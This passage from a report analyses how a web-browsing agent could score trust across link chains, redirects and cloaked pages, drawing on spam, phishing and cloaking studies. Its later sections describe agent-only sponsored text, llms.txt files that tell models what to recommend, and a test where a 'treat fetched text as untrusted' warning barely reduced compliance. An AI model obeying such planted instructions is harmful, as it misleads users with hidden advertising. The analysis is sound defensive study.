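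On the same collection of British hosts, with 200 good seeds, this method found 5% to 17% more good sites in the top ranks than TrustRank did. Adding known spam sites to the starting information made almost no difference. For one university host, 500 spam sites raised disbelief from 0 to 0.0006, while belief stayed at 0.07 and nearly all the rest was uncertainty. Niu and colleagues explain that disbelief shrinks as it passes along links. Warnings therefore weaken with distance, as recommendations do. This is a problem for an agent because missing a warning about malware can do far more harm than missing a recommendation.

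### The objection that trust is not transitive

Song and Barber write that trust is transitive, "albeit with some reduction". Bruce Christianson and William Harbison had argued against transitivity in *Why Isn't Trust Transitive?* (1996), a paper on computer security. They objected to systems in which Bob can add to the things Alice trusts without her consent, and perhaps without her knowledge, so that she no longer controls what she relies on. Reducing the trust at each step doesn't solve this problem, because Bob still decides what to add.

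When the agent follows the links from A to E, it comes to rely on the blog because a stranger posted a link to it, although neither the user nor the project's maintainers agreed to this.

Referral trust answers part of the objection. Alice can decide to trust Bob only to recommend mechanics, so she has at least consented to a particular kind of advice. Such limits seem to be normal among people. *CAT* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on predicting trust in social networks, cites a study in which fewer than 1% of people trusted their friends in all contexts. But a hyperlink has no field for the kind of trust it conveys, so an agent has to infer that from the surrounding text.

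The two-state model avoids the objection because it uses links only as evidence. If 95% of the links on good pages lead to good pages, a link from a good page is evidence that its target is good, whether or not the author meant to vouch for it. Using a link as evidence requires nobody's consent, but consent matters when the score determines what the agent may do. An agent could reasonably put the probability that E is good at 0.88 and still lack the user's permission to run E's installer.

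### TrustRank on 31 million sites

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on AltaVista's 31 million sites, starting from 178 hand-picked seeds. To build a test sample, they ranked the sites by PageRank and cut the list into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total PageRank. The first group had 86 sites and the last had 5 million. They drew 50 sites at random from each group, and one of the researchers judged all 1,000 by hand. Of these, 748 were usable, 613 of them good and 135 spam. Most of the others had disappeared, were empty or duplicated a better-known site.

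The researchers then ranked all the sites again by TrustRank and cut the list into groups the same sizes as the PageRank groups. The top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam, whereas spam made up nearly 20% of the second PageRank group. Spam sites from that PageRank group fell seven groups on average, while most good sites stayed roughly where they were.

Lower in the ranking, TrustRank separated the sites less well. In the eleventh group, 31% of the usable sample sites were spam. If a search engine had accepted only the top ten groups, 86% of the sample sites it accepted would have been good, but it would have rejected 45% of the good ones. If it had accepted the whole sample, 82% would have been good.

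These figures imply that about 78% of the rejected sites were good. A low TrustRank score was weak evidence that a site was bad, although a very high score was strong evidence that it was good.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance. A site's TrustRank also depends on how many routes lead to it and how many links the pages along those routes contain, so a site three links from a seed can outrank a site one link away. Gyöngyi and colleagues did not report how much spam they found at each distance. Their sample also favoured prominent sites, since those matter most in search results. An agent that follows a link from a forum thread may well reach an obscure site, where there was the least evidence for TrustRank to use.

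### Communities with many seeds

The number of seeds on a topic also affects the score. Wu, Goel and Davison (2006) showed in *Topical TrustRank* that a page's TrustRank is an average of the scores it would get from each topic's seeds alone, weighted by the number of seeds on each topic.

In Wu and colleagues' example of eight pages, one topic has a single seed and another has two. TrustRank gives a page one link from the single seed a score of 0.060, and a page two links from the other topic's seeds a score of 0.085. If the more distant page were spam, TrustRank would still rank it higher. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate a separate score for each topic and add the scores, which gives every topic equal weight. The nearer page then scores 0.173 and the more distant one 0.152.

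They tested this on about 350,000 Swiss sites, of which a search engine had labelled 3,589 as spam. They took their seeds from a directory with 20 topics and divided the ranked sites into 20 groups, as in the TrustRank experiment. The top ten groups contained 90 spam sites under PageRank, 58 under TrustRank and 42 under the topical version. Further adjustments, such as using finer topics and removing weak seeds, reduced that to 33. When they divided the seeds at random instead of by topic, they found 55 spam sites on average, so most of the improvement came from the topics. A drawback of equal weights is that spam pages in small communities move up.

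For an agent, how trust depends on topic may matter more than the ranking. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the topic drifts with distance from a starting page. The maintainers of a program's documentation probably know which pages about that program are sound, but they may know little about the subjects three links away. Distance could therefore make a seed's recommendation less relevant even where the distant pages are no worse.

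In a second collection, which held 65 million pages from 2001, trust spread from about 194,000 seed pages but never reached roughly 80% of the collection.

### How alike linked sites are

Castillo and colleagues tested approximate isolation more directly on their British hosts. For each host, they calculated the share of spam among the labelled hosts it linked to, and the share of spam among the labelled hosts that linked to it.

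Incoming links clearly separated spam hosts from normal ones. For more than 85% of spam hosts, over 70% of the labelled hosts linking to them were also spam. For more than 75% of normal hosts, less than 20% of the labelled hosts linking to them were spam. Almost all normal hosts linked mostly to other normal hosts, while spam hosts linked to both spam and normal hosts.

An agent needs the figures for outgoing links, because it knows the page it is on and wants to judge the next one. Those figures suggest that g is high and b is well above 0, which counts against plain dampening. But Castillo and colleagues plotted the outgoing shares without giving averages, so the text has no value for g or b. They also counted 3,106 hosts under domains such as .ac.uk and .gov.uk as normal without inspecting them. Universities and public bodies often link to one another, so this may have made linked hosts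 look more alike than they would in a random sample.

The same researchers also tested how many links away information about spam remains useful. They trained a classifier to label each host from its content and links, then spread its predictions through the network with a random walk that either continued along a link or started again at each step. The walk improved the results when the probability of continuing was between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.3, a host three links away gets a weight of 0.3³, or about 0.03, compared with 0.61 for TrustRank's usual factor of 0.85.

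Even then the gains were small. The researchers measured success with the F-measure, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Their better classifier scored 0.723 on its own. Spreading its predictions backwards along links raised this to 0.733, but spreading them forwards, as TrustRank does with trust, lowered it to 0.716.

The researchers got better results by giving the classifier the average prediction for each host's direct neighbours as an extra input and running it again, which raised the F-measure to 0.750. A second round, which brings in information from two links away, raised it to 0.763, and further rounds made no significant difference. So once software had examined a host itself, nearly all the further improvement came from hosts within two links. Niu and colleagues, who relied on links alone, found that searching deeper helped only up to a point.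 With 200 good seeds, searching 20 links deep gave almost the same results as searching six.

### Predicting credibility from the web graph

More recent studies have tried to predict whether a site is credible, which is closer to what an agent needs to know than whether it is spam. In *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*, Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024) collected 3,211 news sites with reliability labels, mostly from the rating website Media Bias/Fact Check. For each site, they recorded the ten sites it linked to most and the ten that linked to it most. They then trained a graph neural network, a model that predicts each site's reliability from its own features and those of the sites connected to it by links.

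The network classified 84% of the sites correctly and had an F-measure of 0.82. The best model without the graph was almost as accurate, but its F-measure was only 0.76. A site's outgoing links were more informative than its incoming ones, perhaps because the site's owner controls only the outgoing links. The researchers used only direct neighbours because of cost, so their results do not cover more distant sites.

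Carragher and colleagues also used links to look for unreliable news sites that nobody had listed yet. They found sites that linked heavily to at least three known unreliable ones and checked where else those sites linked. Their classifier rated 29% of the destinations as unreliable, compared with 10% of all the neighbours of the labelled news sites and 0.1% of a random sample of domains. The classifier was trained only on prominent news sites, so its estimate for random domains is rough. But a manual check of 200 sites that had passed all the filters found that 47% frequently published misinformation, and most of the others weren't news sites. So closeness to several bad sources seems to be a useful warning.

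Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *CrediBench*, building monthly graphs from Common Crawl, each with more than 40 million domains and about a billion links. Their models predicted expert credibility scores, from 0 to 1, for 11,520 news domains. Predicting the average score for every domain gives a typical error of 0.167. A graph neural network that used only the links reduced the error to 0.128.

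The researchers also varied how many links away the network looked and how many neighbours it sampled at each step. The table gives the typical error, so lower is better.

| Neighbours sampled | Within 1 link | Within 2 links | Within 3 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.147 | 0.148 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.141 | 0.143 | 0.138 |
| 30 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.129 |
| 50 | 0.142 | 0.135 | Ran out of memory |

Looking three links away helped when the network could sample 30 neighbours at each step, but not when it could sample only five. An agent that has followed a single path knows one neighbour at each step, so its situation is closest to the first row. These numbers measure how far a predictor should look, not how quickly pages get worse. Distant domains can help identify a domain's neighbourhood even if they are no less credible than near ones.

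A site's text was more informative than its links. A model using only the text had an error of 0.118. Adding links reduced the error to 0.111, and averaging over several months reduced it to 0.107. The largest error on a single domain was 0.763 for links alone, compared with 0.506 for text. Because an agent judges one page at a time, these large errors should matter more to it than the average error.

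Kondrup and colleagues also asked GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025, to rate domains from their names. Its error was 0.162, or 0.158 when it could search the web, which is hardly better than predicting the average. Larger and newer models may well do better, but an agent shouldn't assume it can recognise a credible site by its address.

The results also depend on what "good" means. In a further test, the researchers trained a classifier on one kind of bad domain and tested it on a mixture that also included phishing and malware. When trained on misinformation alone, it was right 47% of the time, which is worse than chance. A site can publish honest news and distribute malware, or publish misinformation without distributing malware, so one estimate of g can't cover both.

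Wang and colleagues found a different effect of distance in social networks. Their model predicted which members of three consumer review sites would trust one another, and it did best when it used only direct neighbours. Including more distant neighbours made it slower and less accurate. Earlier researchers had preferred two or three links, and Wang and colleagues suggest that their result differed because their networks included products as well as people, which added noise, and because the model's initial data already contained information from further away. The review sites recorded only whom people trusted, so the researchers used random pairs without a recorded relationship as examples of distrust. The model therefore learned whom people say they trust, and those people may not be trustworthy.

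### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured the share of good pages at one, two and three links from a trusted page, and no other published study appears to have done so. Every attenuation rule depends on that share, so E's scores of 0.88 in the two-state model and 0.61 under dampening are both assumptions.

Filling the gap by comparing pages at different distances would take a lot of work. With g = 0.95, the model predicts that 86% of pages three links away are good if b is 0, and 88% if b is 0.2. Researchers would have to judge more than a thousand pages at that distance to tell the two apart reliably. They could estimate g and b directly with less work by taking pages already known to be good or bad and judging the pages they link to. A smaller sample of longer paths could then test whether the formula holds, or whether the way the agent reached a page changes how likely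 its links are to lead to good pages. The judges shouldn't know how far each page was from the seed, and they should record separately whether the link came from an editor, a commenter or an advertiser.

The links should also be ones an agent would follow. An agent picks links that look relevant to its task, whereas in the model it picks at random. This could make g higher if relevant links tend to be ones that authors chose with care. But attackers also make their links look relevant, so a random sample would underestimate how often an agent picks them.

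## How should redirects between the link and the page be counted?

So far, E has been scored as if the redirect from D changed nothing. That is risky because D is on a well-known company's domain and E is on a week-old one. If the agent judges E by D's domain, it will trust a stranger's download page as much as the company's own pages. But if it distrusts every redirect, it will give lower scores to a large part of the ordinary web.

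### Kinds of redirect

A server redirect happens before any page appears. Every response from a web server includes a three-digit status code, and a code in the 300s with a new address makes the browser request that address instead. Code 301 means the move is permanent, and 302 means it is temporary.

In a page-level redirect, the server delivers a page that then sends the browser elsewhere. *Short Path to Phishing* (Odgerel, Nosyk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. A meta tag is a line in the page's code that gives the new address and the number of seconds to wait. A script is a small program that runs in the browser and can send it to a new address, sometimes only for certain visitors. Software that downloads the text without interpreting the tag or running the script stays on the first page.

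Link shorteners such as Bitly and TinyURL store a long address and provide a short one that redirects to it. Most let anyone create a link, but some serve a single organisation. The BBC has bbc.in, and The New York Times has nyti.ms, which runs on Bitly's servers. Odgerel and colleagues write that most links on shorteners are benign, though the short address hides the destination. Many shorteners also count clicks, which is the main purpose of tracking redirects. In a tracking redirect, an advertiser's server records the click and then forwards the visitor.

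How a redirect works matters less for trust than who chose its destination. When a site moves, its owner chooses the new address. With a link shortener, the person who created the short link chooses the destination. With an open redirect, whoever wrote the link chooses the destination, usually by including it in the link's address.

### What fetch tools report

The documentation for Anthropic's fetch tool describes the address in each result as the one "that was fetched". That could mean the address Claude requested or the one where the redirects ended. The tool doesn't support pages that scripts build in the browser, so it probably misses script redirects too.

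Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses a tool to fetch web pages. According to Anthropic's documentation, when an address redirects to a different host, the tool stops and returns both addresses, and Claude must make a second request to continue. This gives Claude a chance to judge the new host. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), an outside inspection, found that the tool follows redirects within the same host automatically. In the more cautious permission modes, the user must also approve any domain that the settings don't already cover. However, Claude usually receives an answer that a smaller model has extracted from the page, so it may not see clues about who runs the new site.

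### Eleven million redirects

In *Not Here, Go There*, Garg, Alam and colleagues (2025) measured how redirects normally behave, using a sample of 27.3 million addresses that the Internet Archive had first saved between 1996 and 2021. About 40% of them redirected in June 2023. That September, they crawled these addresses again, following up to ten redirects each, and 11 million were still redirecting.

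Of the 11 million chains, some 6.9 million ended after one redirect, 2 million after two, and about 670,000 after more. The crawler could not follow the other 1.5 million because the new address was invalid or the redirect was in the page itself. Half of all the chains, including those 1.5 million, ended in errors. Only 0.42% continued past four redirects, so a tool that stops after five, as Google's crawler does, misses very little. Such a limit helps against endless loops but has little to do with trust.

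The remaining 9.5 million chains reached an end. The table shows how each chain's final address differed from its first. A registrable domain is the part of an address that one party registers, such as example.com.

| What changed | Addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the form of the address, such as http to https | 6 million | 63% |
| The page, but not the host | 1.25 million | 13% |
| The subdomain, such as radio.wosu.org to news.wosu.org | 0.86 million | 9% |
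| The registrable domain | 1.45 million | 15% |

The first row covers routine changes to a site's own addresses. About 4.6 million addresses moved from http to the encrypted https, and another 1.1 million gained or lost "www". One address on the app-review site 148apps.com went through four redirects, which switched on encryption, added "www", switched encryption off again while adding a slash at the end, and switched it back on. The visitor never left the site, but reducing trust by 15% at each redirect would leave only 52% of it.

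The number of redirects also depends on the software that follows the link. Claude Code's tool changes http to https before it sends a request, so it never encounters the redirect from http to https, which is the most common one in the sample. Garg and colleagues found that a command-line program could load Google's home page over http, whereas a browser ended up at the https address. If redirects counted as hops, two agents could follow the same link to the same page and give it different scores.

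A new registrable domain is more informative because somebody else may now control the page. For example, teragram.com, the site of a company that SAS bought, forwards to sas.com. A rule that responds only to a change of registrable domain would not interrupt 85% of the completed redirects. Claude Code's stricter test, a change of host, would also stop at subdomain changes, interrupting about 60% more often.

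The domain is only a rough guide to the owner. In 175,000 of the 1.45 million cases, only the domain's ending changed, as when irishpost.co.uk became irishpost.com under the same owner. Conversely, free hosting services put many customers' sites under one domain. A lapsed domain can also change hands without any redirect.

The shares in the table may differ for links that agents follow today, because the sample came from an archive and many of the addresses were old. The crawler also missed page-level redirects, so there may have been more domain changes than it recorded.

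### Common destinations

Garg and colleagues also looked for pages where many redirects ended.

| Destination | Domains that forward there | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| An online pharmacy, pharm-discount.net | 323 | Affiliate marketing |
| Twitter's login page | 282 | "Share" buttons on articles |
| Google's home page | 273 | Closed services and abandoned sites |
| A domain registrar's default page | 141 | Expired or inactive sites |
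| The Internet Archive's error page | 131 | Abandoned sites, all under .work |
| A Rick Astley music video | 82 | A prank by the owners of adult sites |
| USA Today's home page | 48 | Old addresses of local newspapers |

The pharmacy received visitors from 1,242 addresses on 323 domains, all with pharmacy themes. The final address contained the kind of tag shops use to pay commission to whoever sent the customer. An agent comparing prices across these domains would be seeing the same shop's prices each time, and could notice this only by checking where the redirects ended.

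Several of the other destinations belong to reputable organisations but don't have what the visitor came for. An old link to a Palm Beach Post article may now lead to USA Today's home page. The two newspapers probably have the same owner, so the agent has no new party to trust, but whoever linked to the article was not recommending that home page. The agent therefore also needs to check whether it has reached the right page.

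### Successful responses without the right page

Status code 200, or "OK", is supposed to mean that a request succeeded. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) tested in October 2026 how often the page returned with that code was the one requested. The 7,293 pages tested came from popular sites, sites that cater to language models, and sources cited in answers to expert questions. About 60% returned code 200, and a language model labelled 20.9% of those responses as lacking the page's main content. A closer review of a sample suggested that the labels were somewhat too harsh, lowering the estimate from 25.5% to 20.0% for the fifth of the data that the sample came from.

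Some of the failures were empty page frames that needed a script to fill. Others were bot checks, error messages, placeholder pages on unused domains, or the site's home page in place of an article. Many of these substitutions involved no redirect. Zhang also requested made-up addresses from each site, and 13% of the sites that answered returned the success code 200. Of 172 such responses, only 42 had redirected to the home page. Even a complete record of redirects would therefore miss most substitutions of this kind.

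If a link returns the wrong page, a source that still supports a claim can appear not to. Zhang fetched cited sources again to check whether they still supported their claims. When every response with code 200 counted as the real page, 21.9% of the sources that had supported a claim in 2023 no longer seemed to. After Zhang excluded unusable responses, the figure was 5.8%.

One combination of simple checks caught 86% of the unusable responses and wrongly flagged 6% of the usable ones. It flagged any response that had fewer than 930 characters of text, resembled the site's response to a made-up address, or came from the home page when the link pointed to an inner page. A language model that judged the responses without special training caught only 57% of the unusable ones, mainly because it accepted empty frames as content.

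Pages that had moved were harder to judge. Zhang notes that judging them requires comparing the response with what the requested address should return, which the best detectors didn't do. An agent has some of the information it needs for this, since the link's text and the surrounding sentence usually describe what the author was pointing to. Zhang recommends that fetch tools label every response as content, error page, placeholder and so on. The tools should also report the final address so the agent can see whether the domain has changed.

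### Redirects that hide a destination

Open redirects are common on popular sites. *Do (Not) Follow the White Rabbit* (Khodayari, Glauber and Pellegrino, 2025) reports them on about 8.7% of the top 10,000 sites, including DoubleClick, Google's advertising service. The data are from 2022 and 2023, so some of those sites will have fixed the problem since. But part of the search used a lightweight method that missed 35 of 46 known cases in a test, so the true share was probably higher. Google and Microsoft often pay no reward for reports of open redirects, which may help explain why so many remain.

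In *How often are redirects used in phishing in 2026?*, Kopriva (2026) reviewed slightly more than 350 phishing emails for the SANS Internet Storm Center and found that a little over 21% contained a malicious link that went through a redirect. The monthly share fell from 32% in January to 16.5% in March. The emails came from Kopriva's own filters and traps and from people who sent them in, and Kopriva calls the sample far from representative. The redirects included tracking and advertising systems, logout pages and a few link shorteners, and not all of them were fully open.

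These figures don't make a redirect alone suspicious, since 40% of the archived addresses also redirected. A change of domain may be a better warning. About 5% of the archived addresses redirected to another registrable domain, while 21% of the phishing emails used a redirect, presumably to another domain in most cases. But emails and archived addresses are different samples, and legitimate newsletters are full of tracking links. A fair comparison would need the share of legitimate links that redirect to another domain, measured in the places where agents find links.

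Some attackers pass their links through several respected companies. Many email security services replace the links in incoming messages with links to their own servers, which check the destination when somebody clicks. LevelBlue's *Weaponizing Safe Links* describes a phishing link that went through six such redirects at four security vendors (Cisco, Trend Micro, Barracuda and EdgePilot). In another campaign, the chain went through three vendors and a legitimate marketing platform before it reached a newly registered domain. LevelBlue, which also sells email protection, rarely saw chains of two or more services in 2024. They became more common during 2025, and chains of three or more peaked in January 2026.

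### Three ways to count D

An agent could ignore the redirect at D, count it as another hop, or give D no credit and judge E on its own.

To see the difference, suppose the agent's software scores every page on a familiar domain at 0.95, however the agent got there, and scores all other pages by dampening at 0.85. A page on an unfamiliar domain, linked from the blog at C, then scores 0.61. The table compares four links that might appear on that blog.

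| Link on the blog | Ignore redirects | Count each as a hop | Judge the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, which forwards to E | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| A familiar site that tidies its address in four redirects | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| A short link to a familiar site | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| A familiar site that has moved to an unfamiliar domain | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

If the agent ignores redirects, the content keeps the score of the requested address, so E gets the full trust given to the company's name. Counting hops lowers E's score only to 0.81 but lowers the familiar site's to 0.50, even though the familiar site deserves more trust and redirecting only tidied its address.

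When the agent judges the destination, it looks up the final domain and treats the blog as though it had linked there directly. With an open redirect, this is nearly accurate, because the link's author chose E. The score of 0.61 is a maximum, and E's own features, such as the age of its domain, may lower it. With other kinds of redirect, the destination may also have changed since the blogger posted the link.

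### Resetting the count

An agent should measure distance from the seed, not from the last familiar domain on the path. A familiar page can keep its own score at any distance, since an encyclopedia article is no less accurate when the agent finds it through a spam-filled forum. But that score reflects functional trust, which covers only what the familiar site publishes. Trusting a page because a familiar site redirected to it would require referral trust, and the owner of an open redirect has made no referral.

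If D were 20 links from the seed, dampening alone would leave it with a score of 0.04. If the count starts again at D because the company is familiar, D's score returns to 0.95 and E gets 0.81 after one more hop. An attacker could therefore cancel any amount of lost trust by sending the agent through D, without breaking into the company's site or persuading anyone there to recommend E.

Long chains would not stop the attacker either. In the six-redirect chain that LevelBlue described, every vendor would restore the score, and only the final step would reduce it. Removing D from the list of familiar domains would help only until the attacker found another open redirect, and about 870 of the 10,000 sites (8.7%) had one. OpenAI rejected a list of well-known sites partly because of such redirects.

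### Short links and sites that move

Giving D no credit must not penalise honest redirects too much, and it does little harm to short links. If a Bitly link leads to a USA Today article, the agent judges the article as USA Today's and gives Bitly neither credit nor blame. The BBC's own short links also lose nothing, provided the agent recognises the BBC site they lead to. If a short link leads to an obscure page, the agent can rely only on the linking page's endorsement, as it would with an ordinary link.

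Many redirects to another domain are just as easy to judge. Adobe's Indian domain, adobe.co.in, forwards to adobe.com, and the regional Allrecipes sites forward to allrecipes.com. In both cases the destination is at least as well known as the original address.

The difficult case is a trusted site that moves to a domain the agent doesn't know. In the table, it scores the same as D and E under all three rules, so the agent can't tell an honest move from an abused redirect by the domains alone. A similar name doesn't show that the move is honest, because anyone can register a familiar name with a different ending. Garg and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a visitor sent from secure-login.com to a fraudulent secure-login.net.

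The old site's home page is a better clue to whether the site has moved. If it also forwards to the new domain, the owner has probably moved, because an outsider who exploits an open redirect controls where one link leads but cannot make the whole site forward visitors elsewhere. The agent could then extend some of its trust in the old site to the new one, though perhaps not all, since someone who bought the old domain could set up the same redirect.

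When a redirect leads to another domain, the agent can usually lower the score and keep reading, and ask the user only when it wants to do something risky with the new page. Asking about every change of domain would be a poor substitute for these checks. The questions would come often, since 15% of completed redirects end on another domain, and OpenAI warns that frequent warnings can train people to click through them without thinking.

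On the way from A to E, the agent can open the home page on D's domain. If it finds the company's ordinary site there, the company hasn't moved to E, and its reputation is no reason to trust the installer. The agent can then go back to the project's documentation at A and look for a link to E's domain. If the developers had moved their downloads there, they would probably have updated that page.

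## Does the agent receive the page that other visitors see?

The blogger who wrote C presumably opened the linked page in an ordinary browser before recommending it. Trusting E because of the blog assumes that the agent will receive the page the blogger saw. But a server can send different content to different visitors from the same address, which is called cloaking. Cloaking needs no redirect, so even a complete record of the agent's route would not reveal it.

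Cloaking undermines attenuation by lowering g, the probability that a link on a good page leads to a good page. On the real web, g is probably high because most authors can recognise a bad page and avoid linking to it, but they can't do this if they see only a harmless version. Suppose 95 of every 100 links on good pages lead to pages that look good in a browser, but 5 of those 95 pages send agents something harmful. Then g is 0.90 for an agent, although researchers who checked the pages in a browser would report 0.95. A cloaked page can also show agents different links, which lead to pages that no human reader could reach from it.

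### How a server recognises an agent

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) describes four kinds of signal that a server can use. The examples in the last column come partly from *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025), which proposes an attack on agents.

| Signal | What the server checks | What suggests an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | The User-Agent string, in which the visiting program names itself | A name such as ChatGPT-User or Claude-User |
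| Network address | Where the request comes from | A data centre, or a range of addresses that an AI company has published |
| Client fingerprint | Encryption settings, browser properties and whether scripts run | A browser property that automation software switches on |
| Behaviour | Timing, clicks and mouse movements | A form filled in instantly |

AI companies publish their agents' names and network addresses so that site owners can decide whether to admit them, but an attacker can use the same information to identify agents. An agent can change its declared name by editing one line of text, but a new network address costs money, and a convincing browser fingerprint requires a full browser.

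### Cloaking against search engines and scanners

*Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) traces cloaking back to at least 1999. Spammers showed search engines a page full of popular search terms but sent people who clicked on the result to a scam. In one of the paper's examples, a search for a celebrity's Twitter account led to a fake antivirus program.

Researchers detect cloaking by fetching a page once as a crawler and once as a browser, then comparing the copies. Wu and Davison described an early version in *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* in 2006. Wang, Savage and Voelker used the method on 47 million search results between March and August 2011. For searches about medicines, 9.4% of Google's results were cloaked, as were 7.7% of Yahoo's and 4.0% of Bing's. For trending topics, around 1% or fewer were cloaked. The search "viagra 50mg canada" had the highest share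 on Google, at 61%.

*Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) examined ten cloaking programs from underground markets, priced from $167 to $13,188. The six most sophisticated all checked the visitor's network address, its declared name and the page it came from. Some used a list of search engines' network addresses that cost $350 a year and was updated twice a day. The researchers then tested 135,577 URLs from Google's search results and advertisements, and found cloaking in 11.7% of the search results for luxury goods and 4.9% of the advertisements for weight-loss products and mobile apps. They chose these subjects because spammers favour them, so the shares for the whole web must be much lower.

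Phishing sites use cloaking to hide from security scanners by showing them a harmless page. *CrawlPhish* (Zhang, Oest and colleagues, 2021) analysed 112,005 phishing sites from 2018 and 2019 and found that 31.3% cloaked with scripts that ran in the visitor's browser. The share grew from 23% in 2018 to 34% in 2019. These figures leave out sites that cloaked on the server. An agent that resembles a scanner would probably get the harmless page. An agent that drives an ordinary browser could get the phishing page, and the browser's built-in warnings might not help, because they depend on scanners that were shown the harmless page.

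With both older kinds of cloaking, a person eventually sees the bad page and can report it. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent's user sees only the agent's answer.

### Comparing an agent's copy with a browser's

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues measured how popular sites treated agents. They started with the top 10,000 domains on the Tranco list of popular sites and got usable results for 4,705 distinct sites. For each site, they fetched the home page and up to two inner pages with a program that imitated the Chrome browser. They changed only the name the program declared, trying 15 alternatives that included AI agents, search crawlers, another browser and an invented research bot.

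News pages and advertisements change from minute to minute, so two copies can differ even if the server treats every visitor alike. To allow for this, the researchers fetched each page as Chrome at the beginning and end of a series and put the other identities in between, in random order. They scored the difference between any two copies from 0 (the same wording) to 1 (no phrases in common), and calculated

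change = (difference from the closer Chrome copy) − (difference between the two Chrome copies)

Suppose the two Chrome copies differ by 0.10, and the agent's copy differs from them by 0.30 and 0.25. The change is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, well above the study's threshold of 0.05. A separate count covered added text that was in neither Chrome copy.

The researchers used a third Chrome fetch, at a random point in the series, to measure the method's false alarm rate. The method flagged this fetch on only 0.9% of sites. Simply comparing two copies would have flagged it on 7.2%, almost as many as the 7.7% to 8.9% for AI names. The researchers also planted changes in test pages, and the method found 97% of them overall but only 42% of the smallest deletions.

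The table gives the results for some of the identities, as percentages of sites.

| Declared identity | Refused | Content altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, at a random point | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User (fetches pages for users) | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User (fetches pages for users) | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| GPTBot (collects training data) | 26.2% | 4.3% |
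| ClaudeBot (collects training data) | 27.8% | 4.1% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |

### Refusals

Between 18% and 28% of sites refused requests made under each AI name. Most of these refusals seem to have been aimed at impostors. The researchers' requests did not come from the AI companies' published addresses, so any site that checked could tell that the declared name was unverified. When the researchers asked Anthropic's own fetcher to retrieve 180 pages that sites had refused to their imitation of it, it received 77% of them. It did not fetch another 14% because of the sites' published rules or opt-outs, and the sites blocked only 2%.

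A refusal is less dangerous than a false page because the agent can see that something is missing, but the agent may then turn to worse sources. If it couldn't open the project's documentation at A, it might look for the installation steps on a site like E. Among popular sites, 26% of government sites and 22% of news sites refused agents that fetch pages for users, compared with 11.5% of software and documentation sites. Those figures are for unverified agents, so the problem mainly affects small developers who have no published addresses.

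Site owners can list the programs they want to keep out in a robots.txt file, but 88% of the refusals of user-directed agents came from sites whose file didn't exclude those agents. Two companies that deliver and protect web pages, Cloudflare and Akamai, served 49% of the sites and accounted for 75% of the refusals. An agent therefore shouldn't take a refusal as a sign that the site's owner is hiding something.

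### Text that only agents receive

Sites altered content much less often than they refused access. Between 3.2% and 4.6% of sites altered it for bots with AI names, compared with 2.9% for the unknown bot, so the AI name accounts for at most 1.7 percentage points. Many of the changes were harmless. Some sites sent a shorter version to anything that wasn't a browser, and others sent crawlers a finished page that a browser would have had to build with scripts.

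Chen and colleagues checked by hand for text that addressed AI systems and was missing from the browser's copy. They found it on four sites. Two served documentation written for coding agents, and one had an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, added a bank's sponsored text to the pages it sent to AI agents, but not to those it sent to browsers or Googlebot.

The researchers don't name the publisher, but they link the case to Schmalbach's *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In* (2026). MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier* reports that The Register, a technology news site, reproduced the finding. TIME had publicly announced the advertisements, which began on 28 July 2026 and went to the roughly 70 AI agents that TIME admits, according to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots*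 (2026). The AI search company Perplexity, which licenses TIME's content, called the advertisements deceptive.

Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* explains that the advertisements are questions and answers about a brand, labelled "sponsored content". TIME wants to earn money from its automated visitors, which outnumber its human readers on most days. The head of its advertising partner, Mobian, argued that AI systems look for trustworthy information about brands and that the advertisements supply it. But Fast Company Middle East points out that the agent's answer may omit the label. An agent that trusts TIME's journalism could then repeat a bank's advertising as though TIME had reported it, and a user who opened the article to check would not find the passage.

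Most text written for AI systems is open to everyone. The researchers searched automatically for wording typical of such text and found it on 77 sites, 76 of which sent the same text to browsers. Of the domains that returned a page, 17% published a file called llms.txt, which describes the site for language models. On about 70 sites, this file included instructions for models on how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer to outside sources, or which of its products to recommend.

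### How the differences changed agents' answers

Chen and colleagues tested whether these differences affected what users would learn. They had each of six language models summarise 331 altered pages and 38 refused ones and answer a question about each page, once from the agent's copy and once from a browser's copy. Another model judged whether a user would learn materially different information.

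Answers from two browser copies of the same page differed materially in up to 25% of cases, so the researchers subtracted that rate. After that subtraction, refusals changed the answers in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, which is unsurprising because a block page contains none of the information the user wanted. Shortened pages changed the answers in 61% to 78% of cases, and pages with replaced content in 31% to 60%. A second judge agreed with the first on 88% of comparisons.

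A separate test used 66 instructions from llms.txt files. The models answered 118 questions about the sites, with the relevant instruction either left in the file or removed. The instruction raised the share of answers that agreed with it from 50.0% to 56.9%. When the researchers told the models to treat fetched text as untrusted data, the share still rose, from 46.8% to 53.5%. The warning made answers slightly less favourable to the sites overall but barely changed the instruction's effect.

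The test used mild instructions about how to describe a company or product, so it doesn't show whether a warning would stop a model from obeying a command to steal data. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters and was far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on a warning alone, because a model can treat a sentence as information rather than a command and still be influenced by it.

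### A parallel web for agents

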